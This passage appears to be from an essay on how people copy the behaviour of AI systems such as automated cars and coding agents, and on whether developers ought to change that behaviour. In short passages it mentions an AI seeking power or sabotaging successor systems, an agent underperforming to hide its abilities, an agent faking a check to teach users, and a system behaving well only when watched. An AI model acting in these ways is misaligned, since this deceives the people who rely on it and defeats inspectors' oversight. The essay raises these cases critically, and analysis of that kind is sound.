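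A developer could do the same exercise with 1,000 people who see what a system does, estimating how many would try it themselves and how many of those would lack the necessary ability. But Askell and colleagues are writing about people who might misuse Claude's answers to their requests, not people who copy its behaviour.

They also warn that Claude could have an "outsized effect on society" if it nudged people towards its own views, because it talks to so many people at once. They want people to keep thinking for themselves and not all end up with the same opinions. Copying could produce the same uniformity even if Claude expressed no opinions, but the warning is mainly about persuasion and dependence.

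Askell and colleagues generally treat harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that happens through another person's free action. In their example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. By this standard, a crash caused by a driver who copied an automated car would still matter, but less than a crash caused by the car itself.

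The comparison with the locksmith is imperfect, because he means to teach and his students know what they are learning. An automated car doesn't set out to teach anyone, which makes its developer seem less responsible. But the driver who copies it may not realize they have learned anything, which makes their action less free than the burglar's. Askell and colleagues list other considerations on both sides, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and whether those affected consented.

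OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If its models decided which instructions to follow based on what OpenAI thought was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

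OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Under the new version, models should also consider the circumstances of people affected and follow relevant social and professional norms.

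Being copied can be a foreseeable consequence of what a model does, so this wording gives developers a reason to consider copying. But the change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI probably still wants its models to look after society mainly by following the rules and the instructions of the people they work for.

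None of these passages is a rule about being copied. A developer can extend them to cover copying, but would have to decide how much weight to give a harm that happens later, through someone who may never have used the system.

### Mild prosocial drives

Some people want AI systems to do more for society than refuse harmful requests. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, MacAskill and Davidson argue for "proactive prosocial drives", which are tendencies to help others without being asked. They compare this to a lorry driver who stops at a crash even though it will delay him. A coding agent with such a drive might notice that the user is a beginner and so mention that it used a disposable copy.

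They expect the benefits to add up as AI systems take on more of society's work. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill described these drives as a middle path, because a system can encourage people to reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view.

One objection is that a company could use such drives to impose its own values, or even to steer public opinion about how governments should regulate it. MacAskill and Davidson answer that companies should choose only uncontroversial drives and publish them. A drive to take copying into account seems uncontroversial when the aim is to prevent rear-end crashes, which almost everyone wants. But people may disagree about how much traffic should slow down to prevent a crash, and a company shouldn't use the uncontroversial aim to hide its choice about that.

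A second objection is that a system that cares about what happens to society might seek power to improve it. MacAskill and Davidson therefore prefer simple rules and virtues to goals. They suggest drives that operate only in particular situations and give way to human control and to rules against deception. They also suggest leaving these drives out of some systems that companies use internally, where a system with bad aims could sabotage the development of its successors.

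A developer who wants a self-driving car to set a good example should give it a rule, such as "leave a longer gap when people are driving nearby", rather than the goal of making people drive better. A car following the rule just leaves the gap, but one pursuing the goal might block a speeding driver or brake to teach someone a lesson.

Prosocial drives could also make it harder to recognise a system that is working against its developers. A system that sabotages research might be seeking power or might believe the research is dangerous. Copying raises a milder version of this problem, because an agent that works more cautiously than it needs to may be setting a good example or hiding what it can do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about any way it is giving less than its best, and an agent that holds back for the sake of copiers should be equally open.

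Readers of the essay raised practical doubts. One argued that if people want an AI to check documents for unexpected dangers, they can ask it to. Another doubted that current training could produce drives that operate only in the right situations. In that reader's small, very early experiments, models trained to follow instructions were cooperative almost everywhere. A reader of Forethought, the newsletter of MacAskill and Davidson's research group, objected to the word "citizen" because an AI isn't a member of the public and perhaps shouldn't learn to act like one in politics.

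The first reader's suggestion works less well for copying than for documents. A user can ask a coding agent which of its habits are unsafe for people to copy, but the driver in the next lane can't ask an automated car. If the developer doesn't consider that driver, the car's users probably won't either.

### The developer's duty and the model's judgement

A developer can have a duty to consider copying even if its system should rarely do so. The developer can compare thousands of interactions, run experiments and ask outsiders to check the results, whereas a model usually has information only about its current task. Askell and colleagues point out that Anthropic can see patterns that individual conversations may not reveal, and OpenAI wrote in March that a model rarely has information about how people will use its answers.

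A system that decided for itself when to allow for copying would often have to guess who was watching, what they could see, whether they would copy it and what abilities they had. It could also repeat the same wrong guess across millions of encounters. An automated car that changed its following distance according to how likely the next driver seemed to copy it would be harder for everyone to predict.

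MacAskill and Davidson suggest that people, helped by separate AI systems, should work out which habits benefit society, and that developers should then train those habits into the systems they release. This division of labour suits the problem of copying. The developer of a self-driving car would choose a following distance in advance, and the car would keep to it without assessing the drivers around it. The developer could revise the distance when it had better evidence.

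Sometimes, though, a user tells a model that they plan to copy an earlier action. A programmer may write, "That worked, so I'll run the same clean-up on the live server," or a user may say that she'll give her father the same medicine. Because the person has described a dangerous plan, the model can respond without a theory about its influence on society. It should explain what made the action safe the first time and what is different now, as a considerate colleague would.

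A developer can't meet its own duty by telling the model to set a good example. The model doesn't control its default settings or what bystanders can see, and it can't find out what people do afterward. If human drivers are following other cars more closely a year after a robotaxi service arrives, the company has to detect the change because its cars won't.

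## Choosing a response and checking that it works

A company that finds drivers copying its cars still has to decide whether to change how the cars drive. A simple rule is to make the change when this is true:

observers per act × chance that each one copies × added harm per copied act > cost of the change per act

The chance of copying is the extra chance that someone does something because they saw the system do it, so people who would have done it anyway don't count. The added harm is how much worse the copied act turns out than what the person would otherwise have done, averaged over all copied acts, most of which end well. The harm and the drawbacks of the response have to be measured in the same unit.

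Suppose 50 people see each of the system's acts, 2 percent of them copy it, and each copied act does an average of 30 cents of harm, equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of a $300,000 crash. On average, one person copies each act, so copying does 30 cents of harm per act. If changing the system's behavior to prevent this harm costs 10 cents per act, the developer should make the change. If only 0.2 percent of observers copy, the harm falls to 3 cents and the change isn't worth making. The change breaks even when about one observer in 150 copies.

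The rule assumes that the change prevents all the harm. A weaker change can be better if it is cheap enough. The table compares the full change with a short note that costs 0.2 cents per act and prevents 15 percent of the harm.

| Response | Net gain per act if 2% copy | Net gain per act if 0.2% copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full change | 20 cents | −7 cents |
| Short note | 4.3 cents | 0.25 cents |

The full change is better when copying is common, and only the note is worth having when copying is rare.

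Many drivers copy only partly, by following the car ahead a little more closely. The developer can therefore estimate the total added harm by multiplying the number of observers by the average harm each one adds. If seeing the act once starts a habit, that average has to include the harm from every later repetition.

The rule also doesn't account for who bears the harm and who the cost. A developer might reasonably give more weight to a dollar of harm to the family in the car ahead than to a dollar of its own costs, because the family never accepted the risk.

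### The number that decides the answer

Doubling any one of the number of observers, the chance of copying or the harm has the same effect on the result, so the number that matters most is the one the developer knows least about. The next table starts from the example in which 2 percent copy and changes one number at a time, using invented ranges.

| Number | Plausible range | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end |
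|---|---|---|---|
| Observers per act | 30 to 80 | 8 cents | 38 cents |
| Chance of copying | 0.1% to 5% | −8.5 cents | 65 cents |
| Harm per copied act | 15 to 60 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Cost per act | 5 to 20 cents | 25 cents | 10 cents |

In the car example, only the chance of copying could reverse the decision. The car's sensors can count the drivers around it, and the company can measure the cost in a trial, but neither will show how many of those drivers copy the car. In programming, the harm may be less certain than the copying. Running a command without reading it can save a few seconds in a disposable copy of a system, but the same command can destroy a day's work on a live one.

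Real figures for the chance of copying are hard to find even when the example is human. In a 2021 survey commissioned by TikTok, 2 percent of teenagers had taken part in an online challenge considered risky and 0.3 percent in a "really dangerous" one, according to the technology site htxt. In the example above, a 2 percent chance of copying would justify the change, but a 0.3 percent chance would not. However, the survey counted teenagers who had taken part, and someone may watch dozens of such videos before joining in once, so the chance per viewing could be far lower. The videos also invite people to copy them, which an automated car doesn't do.

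Tubefilter's *TikTok Safety Study Finds Just 0.3% Of Teens Say They Participate* (2021) reports that teenagers in the study said they judged how safe a challenge was partly by watching other people's videos of it. That method fails when the person or machine in the video has an ability the viewer lacks.

A developer with no figures can at least ask whether the act looks like something people would try. When someone complains about a car advertisement, Ad Standards, a Canadian advertising body, considers whether the driving looks realistic or like a fantasy that people are unlikely to copy. A car following half a second behind another on an ordinary motorway looks realistic, so by this test people might copy it.

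### Five responses

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the behaviour alone | The act is safe to copy, few people see it, or it prevents serious harm | An automated car swerves round a child through a gap that no driver could judge |
| Act within human limits | The people watching can't receive an explanation | An automated car leaves a gap that would be safe for a human driver |
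| State the condition that makes the act safe | The likely copier is using the system | A coding agent mentions that it deleted the files in a disposable copy |
| Show a version fitted to the person | The system knows who will repeat the task | A medical chatbot gives a user a written list of all five warning signs |
| Make the act less visible | Observers gain nothing from seeing it | A barrier hides a line of close-following trucks from the next lane |

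**Leaving the behaviour alone** takes no work and is right for most of what software does. But a developer can choose it wrongly by treating a lack of complaints as evidence that nobody is copying. A driver who crashes while imitating an automated car is unlikely to tell the car's manufacturer, and may not know where the habit came from. The right choice can also change as a product spreads and people see the behaviour more often.

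**Acting within human limits** can help even when the person watching never notices the system, which is why the Leeds researchers recommended that automated cars leave longer gaps behind the car ahead. The developer has to decide whose limits to use, since a gap that suits an alert driver is too short for a distracted one.

Users may also dislike the change. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. The researchers found a way to reduce the distortions, but users were then less willing to accept the text. MacAskill and Davidson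 may be right that a mild annoyance won't drive users away, but a developer should measure how users react before leaving their reaction out of the decision.

Too much caution can also set a bad example. If a chatbot sends everyone with a headache to an emergency department, its users may learn to treat every headache as an emergency and give their relatives the same advice. The relatives lose a day, and people who are seriously ill wait longer.

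**Stating the condition** lets the system keep working in its own way, and it mostly avoids the charge of paternalism because people can still do as they like. The statement has to be specific. A programmer can act on "I ran this on a copy, so make a backup before you run it on the live server", but "Use caution with these commands" could apply to anything. If a coding agent adds such a sentence to every command, users will soon skip all of them, so it should add one only when the act is dangerous without the condition.

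**A fitted version** gives people something they can carry out, like the kitchen tips that Bastani and colleagues chose for their effect on human players. However, the system has to know who the version is for, because a list that suits a nurse may leave out something a patient needs.

A response adapted for people who will copy it can also mislead. Suppose a coding agent has already confirmed that a backup works, then makes a show of checking it again to teach the user to check. This misleads the user about how the agent works, and the user may later rely on a check that the agent hasn't made. The agent could instead say honestly, "I have already tested the backup automatically. If you do this by hand, it helps to open a few of the files first."

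**Making the act less visible** reduces the number of people who might see and copy it. In the Dutch simulator study that put platoons behind a barrier, drivers kept nearly their usual gaps. A coding agent can similarly show a summary of its work instead of a fast stream of commands. But it should keep a full record that users and inspectors can open, because a company that hides risky behaviour from everyone will find it harder to notice when the behaviour is wrong.

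A system that behaves well only when someone is watching is worse still, because a safety inspector will see only its good behaviour. Even a sensible rule for a self-driving car, such as "leave a longer gap when people are driving nearby", has this problem, because an inspector who always drives beside the car will never see the short gap. The company should publish the rule, record when the car applies it, and let inspectors test the car with and without human drivers nearby. The car should respond to traffic, which anyone can check, and never to signs that someone is assessing it.

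### Do warnings stop people copying?

Product warnings help somewhat on average. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes an analysis by Cox and colleagues of 79 comparisons from 15 studies. Warnings increased compliance by an average of 15.7 percent, but in a third of the comparisons they had no effect or made people less careful. Green and Armstrong oppose compulsory disclaimers, so they had no reason to exaggerate the average benefit.

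A badly worded warning can spread the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Green and Armstrong recount research by Cialdini on a sign against taking petrified wood from a US national park. The theft rate was 7.92 percent with the sign and just under 3 percent without it, apparently because visitors inferred from the sign that many others stole. A notice saying that many drivers copy automated cars could backfire in the same way.

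Many people never read the warning. Most people don't know that reclining a car's front seat stops the seat belt from protecting the passenger. Laughery, who studied warnings for nearly three decades, blamed this on the warning being in the owner's manual, which only about 5 percent of owners read (quoted in Rice History Corner's *friday follies the only thing im worried about is running out*, 2020). Warnings on the product can also go unnoticed. *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media* describes experiments in which typical warning labels on alcohol were hard to notice, especially among other text. Pictures and colour made them easier to find.

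Pictures may also work better than words for children, though the evidence comes from a very artificial task. In *The efficacy of picture vs. word danger cues in reducing imitation*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed people a hand reaching for a safe object, such as a cup, or a dangerous one, such as a dagger. Participants then saw a number that determined whether they should press a key with their left or right index finger. People usually respond faster when the correct hand mirrors the one they have just watched, even though the watched hand is irrelevant to the task. Psychologists treat this as a sign of automatic imitation.

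With dangerous objects and no warning, children aged 7 to 13 responded in 638 milliseconds when the hands matched and 677 when they didn't. Showing the Chinese word for "danger" did not remove this difference, but showing a picture of bloody fingers did. With the picture, the times were 693 and 699 milliseconds, which were not reliably different.

Adults showed the opposite pattern. Without a warning, they had no tendency to imitate the hand when it reached for a dangerous object, but they did after either the word or the picture. Dong and colleagues suggest that the warning drew adults' attention to the source of the danger, and so to the action. Nobody in the experiment did anything risky, and a difference of a few hundredths of a second is weak evidence of whether someone would pick up a dagger. Still, the finding is a reason to test a warning on the people who will see it.

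Experiments with AI have given mixed results. In 2026 Vicente and Matute told some students that 20 percent of a medical AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80 percent were correct, and a third group nothing about its accuracy. While the AI was on, the groups misjudged 13, 20 and 29 percent, respectively, of the images that it always got wrong. After the researchers switched it off, the groups misjudged 7, 13 and 19 percent, but the differences between them were no longer reliable.

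Their second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Once the AI was off, people who had seen the warning misjudged about 14 percent of the tricky images, while the unwarned group misjudged about 28 percent. In the third, the warned group again did better once the AI was off, but the difference wasn't reliable, and the warning had done little while the AI was on. In the first two experiments, warnings did not reliably change how people classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The warnings may have made people more careful without fully removing the rule they had picked up from the AI.

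In a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, warning people that an AI was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions, whether the warning came before or after they wrote with it. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and participants' stated attitudes moved towards it, even among those who used none of the suggested text.

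By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The results may differ because participants in that study talked with the chatbot and could see it was arguing with them, while most people in the autocomplete study didn't notice that the suggestions were one-sided. If so, warnings would help people least when they copy without noticing, as many drivers seem to.

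These experiments warned people that the AI might be wrong or biased. A warning about unsafe copying is different, because the AI was right to do something but the person should not try it. Telling people not to copy the AI may not be enough. Zoe Hilton, a director of the firm that ran TikTok's survey, writes in Hwb's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges* that just asking young people not to take risks is unlikely to work. She recommends teaching them to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For a coding agent, that means explaining how to recognise a system on which a mistake cannot be undone.

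### Drivers who learned to ignore a car

A change that works in the first week may stop working once people get used to it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated automated car that tried to slow human drivers down, for example by moving into their lane. Its program predicted that drivers would respond the same way every time.

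Forty-five people took part online, and another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, equally often on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

The car slowed people at first. By the last encounters, the online participants had learned to ignore it and passed it more often. The simulator drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid it, and travelled further in the same time. They had practised to expert scores beforehand, so they probably weren't just getting better at the simulator. The online participants' behaviour did not reliably change at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with.

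Sagheb and colleagues then built a program that kept updating its estimate of how each driver was adapting. They compared it with the original program and with a version that added random variation to the car's movements. Twenty people encountered each kind of car 60 times, and only the adaptive car kept influencing drivers. Drivers also found it the hardest to predict. It had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but this is weak evidence for using it on real roads, where cyclists and other drivers also need to predict what a car will do.

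The study shows that people's first response to a machine can be a poor guide to their thirtieth. It doesn't show that copying fades, since the participants slowed down because the car was in their way. A car that sets a good example might have less effect each month, or drivers might learn to cut into the longer gap it leaves. The effect of a bad example might also fade, and then the developer could avoid an expensive change.

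### A test before release

A developer can test a change in six steps:

1. Decide in advance how much copying and harm would justify the change.
2. Measure how people do the task before they see the system.
3. Randomly assign them to see the current version, the changed version or no system.
4. Measure how closely their behaviour resembles the system's, and separately how much harm it does.
5. Take the system away and test them again, both immediately and some weeks later.
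6. Repeat the encounters over days or weeks to see whether the effect grows or fades.

Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the change. The third group shows the effect of practice alone, which several of the driving experiments could not separate from the effect of copying. Participants shouldn't know which version the researchers favor.

The fourth step needs separate measurements of how much people resemble the machine and how safe they are, because either can change without the other. People can adopt a machine's names for things in code without becoming less safe, and drivers can become less safe by cutting in front of a cautious self-driving car, which isn't copying it.

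| Task | Similarity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | How close the person's time headway is to the car's | Collisions in a simulator when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly |
| Programming | How many commands the person runs without reading them | Hours of work lost on a practice server after a destructive command |
| Medicine | How many of the chatbot's five questions the person asks | Dangerous cases that the person wrongly calls harmless |

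The test should include situations that participants haven't seen the system handle. Vicente and Matute did this with the evenly balanced images, which showed whether people had learned a general rule or only the answers to particular cases.

Detecting rare copying requires a large test. If 2 percent of people copy an act, a study with 30 participants has a 55 percent chance of including no copiers (0.98 to the 30th power). In the example at the start of this section, the change was worth making if more than one observer in 150 copied. To be about 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that, a developer would need to test about 450 people and find no copiers. Smaller groups are enough when nearly everyone changes their behavior a little, as drivers do with following distance, because researchers can compare averages.

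Most studies of warnings end too early to show the effect of repetition. *The effectiveness of alcohol label information for increasing knowledge and awareness* notes that studies of drink labels typically measure the effect of one or a few exposures at a single time. People might respond only after seeing a label many times, or they might stop noticing it. A developer who adds a sentence to a coding agent's output should therefore check whether users still act on it after seeing it a hundred times.

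If a longer gap passes the test in a simulator, the company could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its cities and compare how people in the two groups of cities drive when none of its cars is nearby. It should repeat the comparison a year later, when some drivers will have learned to drive among its cars.
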